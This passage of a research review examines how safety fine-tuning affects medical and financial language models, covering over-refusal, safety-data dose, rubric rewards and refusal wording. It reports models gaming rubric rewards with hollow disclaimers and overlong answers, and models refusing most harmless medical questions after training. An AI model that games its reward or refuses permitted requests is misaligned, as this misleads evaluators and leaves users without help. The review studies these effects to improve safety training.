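They say this raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. Those figures match the reward model's gains over the original Qwen3-8B in choosing the better of two answers. Accuracy rose from 64.30% to 86.55% overall, and from 65.64% to 87.39% on safety criteria alone. These are large improvements in marking medical answers, which is a different skill from writing them. Neither figure is an exam score, so neither shows that a model became safer without losing medical knowledge.

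The model that writes the answers scored 91.20% for proficiency and 81.50% for safety when it was trained with one combined score. With a reward that kept safety separate, it scored 90.85% and 90.26%. That would be a large gain in safety with almost no loss of proficiency, but the paper lists identical scores for the reward model in another table, so one of the tables may be wrong.

Geng and colleagues also found that their model did better on HealthBench than copies trained with two other sources of medical feedback, including Gunjal and colleagues' method. They did not train a copy on generic refusals. ProMedical is good evidence for treating safety as a limit that other qualities cannot outweigh, but a generic safety rule could also set such a limit.

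### Wrongful refusals on CARES-18K

A medical harm definition can also make a model refuse far too many requests. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, trained four open models on CARES-18K, a set of more than 18,000 synthetic medical requests, each with a harm level from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe). CARES-18K's eight principles come from sources including the American Medical Association and US health privacy law.

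The scoring is much simpler than a rubric for each question. An answer counts as acceptance, caution or refusal, and its score depends on the harm level:

| Harm level | Acceptance | Caution | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is closer to a refusal policy than to HealthBench, because it doesn't reward the medical quality of the answer. In each cycle, the model answered the training requests and a judge classified the answers. The researchers then trained the model in two ways, once on single answers labelled good or bad and once on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept whichever version did better.

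The reported 42% improvement is for one model, Meditron-8B, the only medical specialist of the four. Its average safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 after one cycle. But the share of harmless requests that it refused or answered too cautiously rose from 17% to 79%. Its F1 score for detecting harmful requests, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose only from 0.82 to 0.90.

About 78% of the requests in CARES-18K are harmful, so a model that refused everything would have a safety score of about 0.78 and an F1 of about 0.88. Meditron-8B scored only slightly higher. A model could get most of this improvement by learning to refuse almost any request, and a medical assistant that refuses four in five harmless questions would be of little use to a hospital.

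The three general models improved less in that first cycle, by 7% to 13%. For Mistral-7B, wrongful refusals rose from 17% to 23%. After five cycles, Nghiem and colleagues measured similar safety scores for Llama-3B (0.81) and Meditron-8B (0.82) under practically the same harm definition, but wrongful refusals were 22% for Llama-3B and 53% for Meditron-8B.

The choice of judge also made a large difference. Meditron-8B had been judging its own answers. When Llama-3B judged them instead, one version of Meditron-8B wrongly refused only 21% of harmless requests, but its safety score was also lower, at 0.70. These results show that taking harm levels from medical ethics is not enough to prevent over-refusal. Nghiem and colleagues did not train a copy on generic safety data, so we can't tell whether generic levels would have caused more over-refusal. They also did not test medical accuracy.

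### Extra training in the profession

Rubrics reward correct and complete answers, which creates a confound that lists of refusals do not have. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric's essential criteria require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, so a model that learns to satisfy them is learning to treat acidosis.

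Other rubrics contain the answer even more directly. For PubMedQA, the exam on research abstracts, *MetaRubric* (2026) builds each training rubric from a template and includes the correct decision as a criterion. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) trains a medical model on both rubrics and questions that have one exact answer. The average reward on these questions rose from 0.29 to 0.59 during training. If such a model later does well on an exam, its definition of harm is probably not the reason.

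Suppose a medical model scores 70% on an exam. One copy is then trained on generic refusals and scores 64%, while another is trained on a physicians' rubric and scores 69%. The five-point difference may not mean that the rubric's safety criteria protected the model's skills, because training on its medical criteria might have offset a loss that the safety criteria caused.

Training a third copy on the same rubric without its safety items would measure the effect of this extra teaching. If that copy scored 72%, the medical criteria alone would have raised the score by two points, and adding the safety items would have lowered it by three.

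A fourth copy could keep the medical criteria and use generic safety items, with the same number of items and total weight. The professional harm definition would account for only one of the five points if this copy scored 68%, and four if it scored 65%. All the copies would need the same questions, training method and number of steps.

Separating knowledge criteria from safety criteria would be difficult. "Gives the correct toxic threshold" tests knowledge, but it also concerns safety because a wrong threshold could kill someone. Experts would have to classify such items before the experiment, and might run it twice, counting the disputed items as knowledge in one run and as safety in the other.

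Two published results come close to parts of this control. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, so the positive criteria were apparently enough for the whole gain. However, a model had written the criteria about mistakes, and the researchers suspect that they were too vague to have much effect. When Geng and colleagues removed the safety data from their reward model's training, its score on safety criteria fell from 90.26% to 79.20%, but its score on proficiency criteria fell only from 90.85% to 89.80%. This suggests that medical and safety criteria teach largely separate things, although the result concerns a model that marks answers rather than writes them.

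Extra teaching may not raise exam scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on medical rubrics lowered Qwen3-4B's MedQA score from 65.2% to 62.6% and left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged (69.0% to 68.9%). Supervised fine-tuning on example answers to the same kind of questions lowered the scores further, to 59.5% and 67.8%. The confound is therefore more serious for open-ended tests, which reward the same things as the training rubrics.

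### When the training rubric resembles the test

A model can get better at satisfying rubrics without giving better advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested Qwen3-4B on two sets of HealthBench criteria, before and after rubric training. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the question-specific criteria, which resembled those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria, which training did not use. Two other language models, comparing answers without a rubric, also judged the answers from before rubric training to be better.

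The trained model's answers were about four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. The reward encouraged such answers. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

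A new reward that gave credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them recovered about a third of the loss, with no change to the criteria themselves. A method that also added conditions for failing each group raised the consensus score to 36.8 and kept MedQA at 65.1%. Two models with the same written standards can therefore differ substantially in safety and skill, depending on how the reward combines the criteria.

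A model can easily satisfy safety items by adding warnings that don't make its answers safer. In *Reward Hacking*, a medical model learned to do this during training, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Judges who rated the answers without a rubric scored them slightly lower for safety than before (5.61 out of 7, down from 5.76) and much lower for factual correctness (4.00, down from 4.85).

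This makes it risky to train and test on the same source. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on the remaining 1,000, much as Gunjal and colleagues did. No conversation appears in both sets, but the criteria in both reflect the same authors' style and preferences. Geng and colleagues built their 795-case test with the same procedure as their training data, although licensed physicians then checked every case. A copy trained on generic refusals would be at a disadvantage on any of these tests, even if it knew just as much medicine.

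Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues partly avoid the problem by also testing on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with its own expert criteria for safety and effectiveness. Changing the judge is another partial remedy. *Rubricon* used the same judge for training and testing, then had two other models rescore the final answers, and the advantage remained. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, but all three judges applied HealthBench's criteria.

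## Whether less safety data explains the gains

A model trained on professional safety data may keep more of its skill simply because it had less safety training. In that case, a few hundred generic refusals would have preserved its skill just as well as a few hundred examples from toxicologists. Testing this explanation requires a clear definition of the amount of safety training, because "less" can mean three things.

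### Examples, updates and share

Dose can mean the number of different safety examples, the number of times training adjusts the model on them, or the share of safety data in the whole training mixture. Researchers call each adjustment an update. Training makes one update per batch of examples:

updates = examples × passes through the data ÷ batch size

A smaller set of safety examples can produce more updates than a larger one. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained models on 700 safety examples in batches of four, for 175 updates. Han and colleagues used 900 examples but made only about 21 updates, because their batches were much larger. Updates also differ in size, since developers choose how far each one moves the parameters.

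*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained for 51,200 updates each, one on 400 worked solutions repeated 128 times and the other on 51,200 solutions used once. The model trained on the smaller set scored 12 to 26 points higher on hard reasoning tests. In a related comparison with the number of updates held equal, repeating 200 examples lowered MMLU scores less than training once on larger sets. A small safety set might therefore protect general knowledge even when the number of updates stays the same, though these examples taught reasoning, not safety.

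Repeating training data can weaken a model's skills when it adds updates. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the share of instructions that Qwen3-8B followed exactly fell from 0.73 after two passes through a support dataset to 0.34 after eight. A hospital's model could therefore lose more skill from many passes through a small safety set than from one pass through a large one.

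The share of safety data can change even when the amount of general data does not. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, increased the number of harmful requests used for its refusal examples from 50 to 465 while keeping the amount of general data the same. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The paper then varied only this share and found the best balance at about 40% general data, where the model was safe on 93.8% of harmful requests and refused 8.8% of harmless ones. Those percentages match 15 out of 16 and 3 out of 34, which are too few requests to locate the best share precisely.

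*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) halved the share of safety data by keeping the same safety examples and adding an equal number of harmless requests worded like attacks. Its 8-billion-parameter models' refusal rate on such harmless requests fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the success rate of real attacks rose by only three to five percentage points. The smaller share of safety data probably does not explain the whole improvement, because the added examples also taught the models to answer suspicious-sounding requests.

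### A dose test with medical safety data

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of safety data, using data based on a medical definition of harm. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 answers from online medical consultations to avoid five risks to patients, such as overconfident diagnosis and health misinformation. The instructions also asked for accurate and useful answers, so most of the rewritten answers give cautious advice rather than refusing. Five licensed clinicians checked 25,000 of them in three rounds.

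The safety set for the dose test contained those 25,000 answers and 20,000 more that a selection program had picked from a pool of mostly rewritten answers. The ordinary medical data were 50,000 unscreened answers from the same website. The researchers drew each training example from the safety set with probability ρ and from the ordinary data otherwise, and kept the total number of updates the same. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 therefore increased both the share of safety data and the number of updates on it.

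HealthBench measured the models' medical skill. For safety, GPT-4 judged their answers to the 466 patient questions in PatientSafetyBench.

| Model and measure | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 19.94 | 20.51 | 21.28 | 20.10 | 19.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 33.46 | 33.89 | 34.20 | 33.19 | 33.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | 37.98% | 42.71% | 55.58% | 64.16% | 74.68% |
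| Qwen3-8B, safe answers | 69.74% | 71.89% | 78.54% | 82.62% | 86.27% |

Both models became safer with every increase in ρ, the share of safety data in the training set. Their medical scores rose until that share reached half, then fell by 1.48 points for Llama and 1.18 for Qwen. The amount of safety data therefore seems to have a small effect on medical scores, even when safety is carefully defined for medicine. Models trained only on safety data scored just 0.14 points (Llama) or 0.44 points (Qwen) lower than those trained without any.

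Differences this small could be chance, since the researchers used a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Another of their comparisons suggests how much scores vary. They trained each model on a pool of 25,000 candidate answers, then trained a fresh copy on a random 20,000 of them. Llama's rate of safe answers rose by 5.6 points, from 57.30% to 62.88%, and Qwen's by 1.9, even though dropping a fifth of the pool at random should barely change its mix of safe and unsafe answers. On HealthBench, Llama scored 0.52 points lower and Qwen 0.45 points higher.

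The smaller set also meant about 940 updates instead of 1,170, so part of the change may come from less training. Still, an apparently trivial change moved the HealthBench scores by more than the difference between ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. The drop after ρ = 0.5 is more believable because the five mixtures ranked in almost the same order for both models. Both were trained on the same data, though, so a quirk in it could have affected both.

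If the drop is real, the cause could be too little ordinary medical data rather than too much safety data. Because total training is fixed, each added safety example replaces an ordinary consultation, which is how Shi and colleagues explain the drop. Adding the safety data without removing ordinary data might not have caused any drop.

The model also learned medicine from the safety answers, because each one answers a real patient's question. A model trained only on generic refusals would probably do very badly on HealthBench. The researchers did not train a version on generic refusals at the same five shares. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a larger share of safety data reduced the model's medical skill only slightly because of the medical definition of harm, or because the examples were full answers to medical questions.

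### Fewer generic examples can also preserve skill

The experiment by Yin and colleagues supports the rival explanation more strongly, because it reduced the loss of skill without any professional definition of harm. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They used a small classifier to estimate, from the model's internal state at each step, how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate for a harmful request stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer.

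The researchers started with 40,000 general safety examples and kept the 700 with the largest drops. For comparison, they selected about 21,600 examples by keyword and about 5,600 with a safety classifier. The table shows results for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its reasoning. Each attack column gives the success rate on JailbreakBench, then on WildJailbreak.

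| Safety examples | Updates | 8B model, attacks | 8B model, MMLU-Pro | 7B model, attacks | 7B model, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 19.0% | 42.7% | 31.2%, 38.0% | 45.4% |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 2.5%, 2.0% | 40.7% | 1.0%, 1.0% | 42.9% |
| 21,600 | 5,400 | 1.0%, 5.2% | 40.8% | 2.5%, 2.4% | 43.4% |
| 5,600 | 1,400 | 4.0%, 6.5% | 40.8% | 1.5%, 1.8% | 43.7% |
| 700 | 175 | 5.0%, 6.0% | 41.7% | 3.0%, 6.0% | 44.7% |

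Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the models' MMLU-Pro scores by 2.0 and 2.5 points, while training on the 700 selected examples lowered them by 1.0 and 0.7. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the 7B model lost 1.9 points with the full set and 0.6 with the 700. The 8B model lost no points on that exam with either set.

Training on the 700 examples made the models roughly as safe as training on the full set. However, the 7B model let through 6.0% of the WildJailbreak attacks instead of 1.0%, so it may have kept some of its skill by being less safe. The 8B model allows a fairer comparison, because it was nearly as safe with 700 examples as with 5,600. It scored 0.9 points higher on MMLU-Pro with the smaller set, but this is within the margin of error of about ±1.3 points for a difference between two scores, assuming the researchers used all of the exam's roughly 12,000 questions.

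Which examples were used may also have mattered as much as how many. Yin and colleagues did not give exam scores for a model trained on 700 randomly chosen examples. In the 8B model, cutting the safety data from 40,000 examples to 5,600 recovered only 0.1 points, and cutting it to 700 recovered another 0.9. Either most of the damage happens early in training, or the selected examples do less damage than others.

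In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the safety data to a single example. They first trained general models on narrow tasks, such as mathematics problems, database queries and summaries of conversations, which made the models less safe. They then trained each model ten times on one refusal to answer "How can I bypass system security checks?"

After the mathematics training, this lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 7.6% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 14.5% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 29.4% to 16.4% for a Mistral model. Each model ended up at least as safe as before it specialised, and none lost more than 0.3 points of mathematics accuracy. With more safety examples, safety barely improved and performance on the task began to fall.

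Re-alignment with generic refusals therefore does not always reduce a specialist model's skill, which contradicts the simplest version of the first premise in the case for professional standards. But the experiment used tasks in which few questions sound dangerous, and it did not measure over-refusal. The harmful requests in the tests were also general, and retraining a model to refuse requests such as help with hacking does not teach it to recognize a fabricated clinical trial.

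The losses in these experiments are also much smaller than the 13-point drop Wu and colleagues recorded on MedQA after supervised fine-tuning. They used different models and data, but a drop that large probably has causes besides the number of examples.

### Over-refusal rises before exam scores fall

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that too much safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests without lowering its exam scores. The researchers trained Meta's first LLaMA models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. About 500 to 1,000 were enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter model was overly cautious with more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

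The model's scores on three standard tests hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test, it scored 77.09 with 2,000 safety examples and 77.16 with none. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, it scored 79.33 with the safety examples and 79.65 without them. These tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so they could not have detected refusals. A hospital relying on such tests could conclude that adding a lot of safety data was harmless.

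Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems mixed with different proportions of generic safety data. The safer models generally refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest.

But increasing the share of safety data did not always make the models safer. A small amount of Aegis, one of the two safety datasets, greatly reduced how often harmful requests succeeded, but adding more sometimes raised the rate again. Adding more of the other dataset, BeaverTails, made the models less safe. In one BeaverTails example, the supposedly safe answer goes along with a request for a way to slip an insect into someone's food. Training on more examples like this teaches models to comply with harmful requests.

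### Different results at the same dose

The number of safety examples can be a poor guide to how much safety a model learns from them. *DataRx* tested this on a medical task by training three models on 9,216 MedQA questions and adding about one randomly chosen safety example per hundred questions.

| Model | Safety data added | Harmful requests answered | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 14.87% | 62.37% |
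| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 78.38% | 61.90% |
| Llama-3-8B | Aegis | 3.28% | 62.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 17.51% | 64.18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 69.49% | 64.41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Aegis | 27.07% | 63.86% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 74.55% | 56.72% |
| Mistral-7B | BeaverTails | 91.68% | 55.85% |
| Mistral-7B | Aegis | 31.93% | 56.40% |

Each model's MedQA accuracy varied by less than one point, although the same number of safety examples made some models much safer and others much more dangerous. With so few examples, generic safety data hardly reduced exam scores, so a professional definition of harm could do little to protect them. It could still make the model safer, or reduce refusals that MedQA does not detect.

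Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to pick better examples, favouring requests where the dataset's reference answer is much closer to a refusal than the model's own answer is. With the same number of BeaverTails examples, this lowered Llama's average rate of unsafe answers across seven tasks from 59.23% to 13.70%. The most useful examples corrected mistakes the model was making. Clinicians might be good at finding such mistakes in a medical model, but this method found general ones without a professional's help.

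Better safety examples can improve both safety and skill without a change in the number of examples. *STAR-1* (2025) compares two sets of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, one with medium quality scores and one with high scores. One model averaged 90.3 on safety and scored 43.0 on reasoning after training on the high-scoring set, compared with 76.0 and 41.6 after training on the medium-scoring set.

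Shi and colleagues also trained Llama on different selections of 20,000 answers from the same pool, with the same number of updates. A random selection gave a HealthBench score of 14.58 and a safe-answer rate of 62.88%, while their own selection method gave 19.04 and 69.31%. The 4.46-point difference in HealthBench score is three times the largest they found by changing ρ. But for Qwen, the scores differed by only 1.2 points across selections.

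All the answers in the pool came from the same website, and most had been rewritten in the same way. The choice of examples therefore had a large effect on Llama even with the source and number fixed. A comparison between a professional and a generic dataset of the same size could find just as large a gap, and that gap might come from example quality instead of the harm definition.

### Equal dose and equal safety

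A better definition of harm might preserve a model's skills by reducing the amount of safety data it needs, so the definition and the amount of data can both explain the gains. If a model learns as much about safety from one example written by a toxicologist as from two generic refusals, a hospital can train it on half as many examples. The model then keeps more skill because it had less safety training.

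Suppose a hospital requires 90% safe answers on an independent medical test, and three training runs give these invented results:

| Training data | Safe answers | Exam points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generic examples | 80% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 generic examples | 90% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 professional examples | 90% | 1.5 |

At equal dose, the professional data save half a point and make the model safer. At equal safety, they save 2.5 points. The larger figure has two parts. Let *L*ɢ(*n*) and *L*ᴘ(*n*) be the skill lost after *n* generic or professional examples, and let *n*ɢ and *n*ᴘ be the numbers needed for 90% safe answers. The saving at equal safety is then

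*L*ɢ(*n*ɢ) − *L*ᴘ(*n*ᴘ) = [*L*ɢ(*n*ɢ) − *L*ɢ(*n*ᴘ)] + [*L*ɢ(*n*ᴘ) − *L*ᴘ(*n*ᴘ)].

The first bracket is the number of points saved by using fewer examples, here 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. The second is the number saved when the number of examples is the same, 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. An experiment that compared only the exam scores of models trained on 1,000 examples would measure the 0.5 points but miss the 2.0 points saved by using fewer examples.

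The run with 1,000 generic examples tests whether the definition explains the other two points. In the table, that run leaves the model at 80%, so reaching 90% takes more generic examples. If it had also reached 90%, the hospital could have saved the two points by using fewer generic refusals. The professional data would then have looked better only because the hospital used fewer examples, perhaps because clinicians' time was expensive and it could afford only 1,000.

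There is some evidence that professional examples can teach more safety than general ones. When Han and colleagues trained models on either 900 medical examples or 900 general ones, the medical set made them safer. They did not test whether a smaller medical set would have matched the general one. *Safety at One Shot* reports contrary evidence from a Llama model that was trained on harmful answers and then repaired with a single example. Each of three general refusals cut its unsafe answers to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal to give tailored financial advice left them at 15.2%. The test covered mostly general harms, though, so a financial example might do better on a test of financial misconduct.

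A practitioner, such as a hospital, mainly needs to know which data will make a model safe enough with the least loss of skill, which requires comparing equally safe models. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a smaller loss comes from using less safety data or from using examples that do less damage. The hospital also has to consider price, since having clinicians review 25,000 answers three times, as Shi and colleagues did, is expensive. A scientist who wants to know whether the definition of safety itself changes the effect of training needs to compare models trained on the same amount of safety data, and should measure safety as well as skill.

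Comparing models at equal safety is not enough to isolate the effect of the harm definition. Two of the Qwen models that Shi and colleagues trained happened to have the same rate of safe answers, 82.62%. One was trained on a mixture with three quarters safety data and scored 33.19 on HealthBench. The other was trained only on 20,000 answers picked by an older selection method and scored 31.32. A hospital choosing between them on these results should take the first, but the gap of almost two points is not evidence for a professional harm definition, because both sets of safety data were built around the same definition.

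## Whether narrower coverage or different wording explains the gains

Two safety training sets of the same size can differ in which subjects they cover and how their answers are worded. If a model keeps more skill after training on a hospital's set than on a generic one, the narrower coverage or the wording could be the cause. Developers could reproduce either feature without asking a profession to define harm.

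### Two predictions about narrow data

Narrow safety data might protect skill, because training on fewer subjects is likely to change less of a model's other behavior. Training a model to refuse requests for lethal doses, for example, is unlikely to change how it reads a balance sheet. But narrow data might also do more damage within the profession. The nurse's question about paracetamol shares many more words with a request for help planning an overdose than with a request for help making a bomb, so a model trained to refuse the overdose request may be more likely to refuse the nurse as well.

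Evidence for the protective effect is thin. The effect also does not easily explain why Wu and colleagues saw mathematics scores fall after safety training. If safety training damages skills unrelated to its subjects, covering fewer subjects may not help much.

There is more evidence of wrongful refusals, which rose sharply when Nghiem and colleagues trained Meditron-8B with medical harm levels. But the training method and the judge may have contributed to the rise as much as the narrow subject did.

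Leaving out harmless requests seems to be a large part of the problem. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on R1-ACT, a general safety set with 859 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The model then refused 18.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A version trained on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful, refused 56.2%. It had seen about a hundredth as much safety data, so too much safety data can't explain the extra refusals.

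Safety training for reasoning models usually aims to make them refuse broad categories of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) distinguishes this from teaching a model where to refuse within a larger subject. A medical model, for example, should be willing to discuss most of toxicology but refuse some requests, and harmful examples alone are a poor way to teach it which ones.

### What FinGuard gains and loses by covering only finance

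In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that flags breaches of financial regulations. Their work shows how narrow coverage affects safety, but not whether narrow training preserves professional skill, because the classifier doesn't answer questions.

The researchers started with 3,120 documents from Chinese regulators. A language model extracted the rules and grouped them, and three senior financial experts revised the result into 35 types of violation. A model then wrote requests that break the rules, along with a harmless counterpart for each. For example, it paired a request for help fabricating financial statements with a question about how to spot fabricated ones. Half of the 495,590 training samples were safe, so the classifier could not do well in training just by flagging everything that mentioned fraud.

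The table gives F1 scores. The general ones are averages over five tests of requests and three tests of answers.

| Classifier | Financial requests | Financial answers | General requests | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 16.69 | 22.91 | 79.18 | 79.60 |
| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 | 81.00 | 82.37 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.50 | 73.49 | 86.78 | 85.91 |
| PolyGuard | 52.46 | 46.08 | 86.11 | 72.14 |
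| Llama Guard 3 | 23.94 | 28.87 | 75.63 | 71.66 |

FinGuard detected general harms slightly better than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. Its narrow coverage made this gain smaller but did not cause a loss. It scored below Qwen3Guard on both general measures and below PolyGuard on requests, but above Llama Guard 3 on both measures.

General coverage also has a drawback, because the general classifiers did badly on financial violations. A financial model trained only on general refusals might keep its skill partly because it never learns to refuse any financial requests.

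FinGuard's result for financial answers is much stronger evidence that it can tell when a rule is broken than its result for financial requests. About 73% of the test requests break a rule, so a classifier that flagged every request would score about 84. Only 31% of the answers break a rule, so flagging every answer would score about 47, compared with FinGuard's 85.43.

Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from outside its training data, which raised its F1 from 68.42 to 93.62. All 100 test requests were violations, so those scores mean it caught 52 before the adaptation and 88 after. The test could not measure false alarms, which are the main danger of training on a narrow subject.

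The choice of safety test could therefore determine the result for a specialist model. A hospital that trained its model on medical harms and tested only for those would not notice that the model had become worse than a generically trained one at refusing to help with fraud.

### Short refusals and refusals with reasoning

Wording can make a large difference even when the safety data are generic. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reasoning models to compare two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a brief refusal. In the other set, sampled from a dataset called SafeChain, the reasoning usually spends several paragraphs on why the request is harmful and how to decline it.

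The researchers trained on each set of 1,000 examples for five passes. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and MATH500, and safety with 1,000 general requests. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
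| General model, before reasoning training | 40.76% | 65.20% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 63.40% | 91.60% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 32.49% | 48.80% | 0.8% |
| After refusals with reasoning | 56.31% | 87.40% | 30.8% |

Short refusals lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and harmful answers by 59.6 points. Refusals with reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but they also lowered harmful answers by only 29.6 points (the paper's text gives 29.1). The model may therefore have kept more skill partly because it learned less about refusing. Still, short refusals lowered accuracy about twice as much for each point by which they reduced harmful answers. This ratio overstates the advantage of refusals with reasoning if the last harmful answers are the hardest to remove.

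On another model, LIMO32B, training on the refusals with reasoning lowered GPQA accuracy by 8.1 points, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Safety training can therefore reduce a model's skill without making it safer.

The amount of training does not explain the advantage of refusals with reasoning. The two sets had the same number of examples, and the longer answers took 1.47 times as long to train on.

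More likely, s1.1-32B learned from the short refusals to stop reasoning. After training on them, it did worse than the general model it came from, as if it had lost everything that reasoning training had added. A medical model that also stopped reasoning might retain the relevant knowledge of pharmacology but still mishandle a complicated case.

Length alone does not seem to determine how safe a model becomes. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short reasoning, or reasoning that followed a template, made models about as safe as long reasoning did. Leaving the reasoning out either failed to improve safety or made the models reason worse. The short versions in that study still included an analysis of the request and a check against a policy, both of which are missing from the single sentence in DirectRefusal.

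### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that the main problem was who had written the refusals. People or other models usually write them, in a style the model in training would not use. The researchers therefore asked s1.1-7B to rewrite each example's reasoning in its own words, and then the final answer. A filter restored the original text whenever a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task. They then trained the model on the result with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

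They tried this on three general safety sets of about 1,000 examples each and used the same training settings for the originals and the rewrites. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety set | Accuracy, original answers | Accuracy, rewritten answers | Safe, original answers | Safe, rewritten answers |
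|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 lost points, while safety fell by 3.2 points. The definition of harm and the requests stayed the same, and the reasoning stayed short. In a published example, the rewritten version is "For safety, I must not answer this question." So a model can keep much of its skill after training on very short refusals, as long as they resemble its own writing.

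STAR-1 gained only 3.4 points from rewriting. Its original answers, which contain long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, had done much less damage than the other two sets. On MMLU-Pro, the broadest of the four exams, accuracy was lower after rewriting (7.6% versus 11.0%).

After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A score below that suggests that the model had problems other than lost knowledge. In R1-ACT's harmful examples, the reasoning ends with a decision to stop and the final answer is empty. The model may have learned to leave exam answers empty too.

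In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and varied only the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% with all of them rewritten. This is good evidence that the text of the answers can by itself cause a large loss of skill.

The evidence about authorship is weaker, because rewriting can change the content as well as the style. One original response refuses to help sell marijuana online and suggests sticking to legal products. Its rewrite also proposes e-books, courses and software, so it gives more help. The rewrites of STAR-1 also condense its reasoning.

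The method also worked on s1.1-32B, where average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 60.1% with the rewritten refusals, compared with 47.0% with the originals. But the rewritten refusals left the model more open to attack. It gave safe answers to 82.0% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 91.6% with the originals.

The loss disappeared when the researchers trained only small adapters on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples. s1.1-7B's accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before safety training, and 98.7% of its answers were safe. The figures for adapters trained on the original examples are suspect because the safety scores on all three tests exactly match those of the model without safety training, but the result for the rewritten examples doesn't depend on them. A generic definition of harm can therefore make a reasoning model safe without measurably reducing these skills.

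### Why another model's answers cause more forgetting

In supervised fine-tuning, a word that the specialist model gives a 50% probability adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a word it gives a 1% probability adds about 4.6. When another model writes the answers, many of the improbable words come from that model's style and have nothing to do with safety. Training still pushes the specialist to reproduce them, which changes parameters it also uses for medicine or law.

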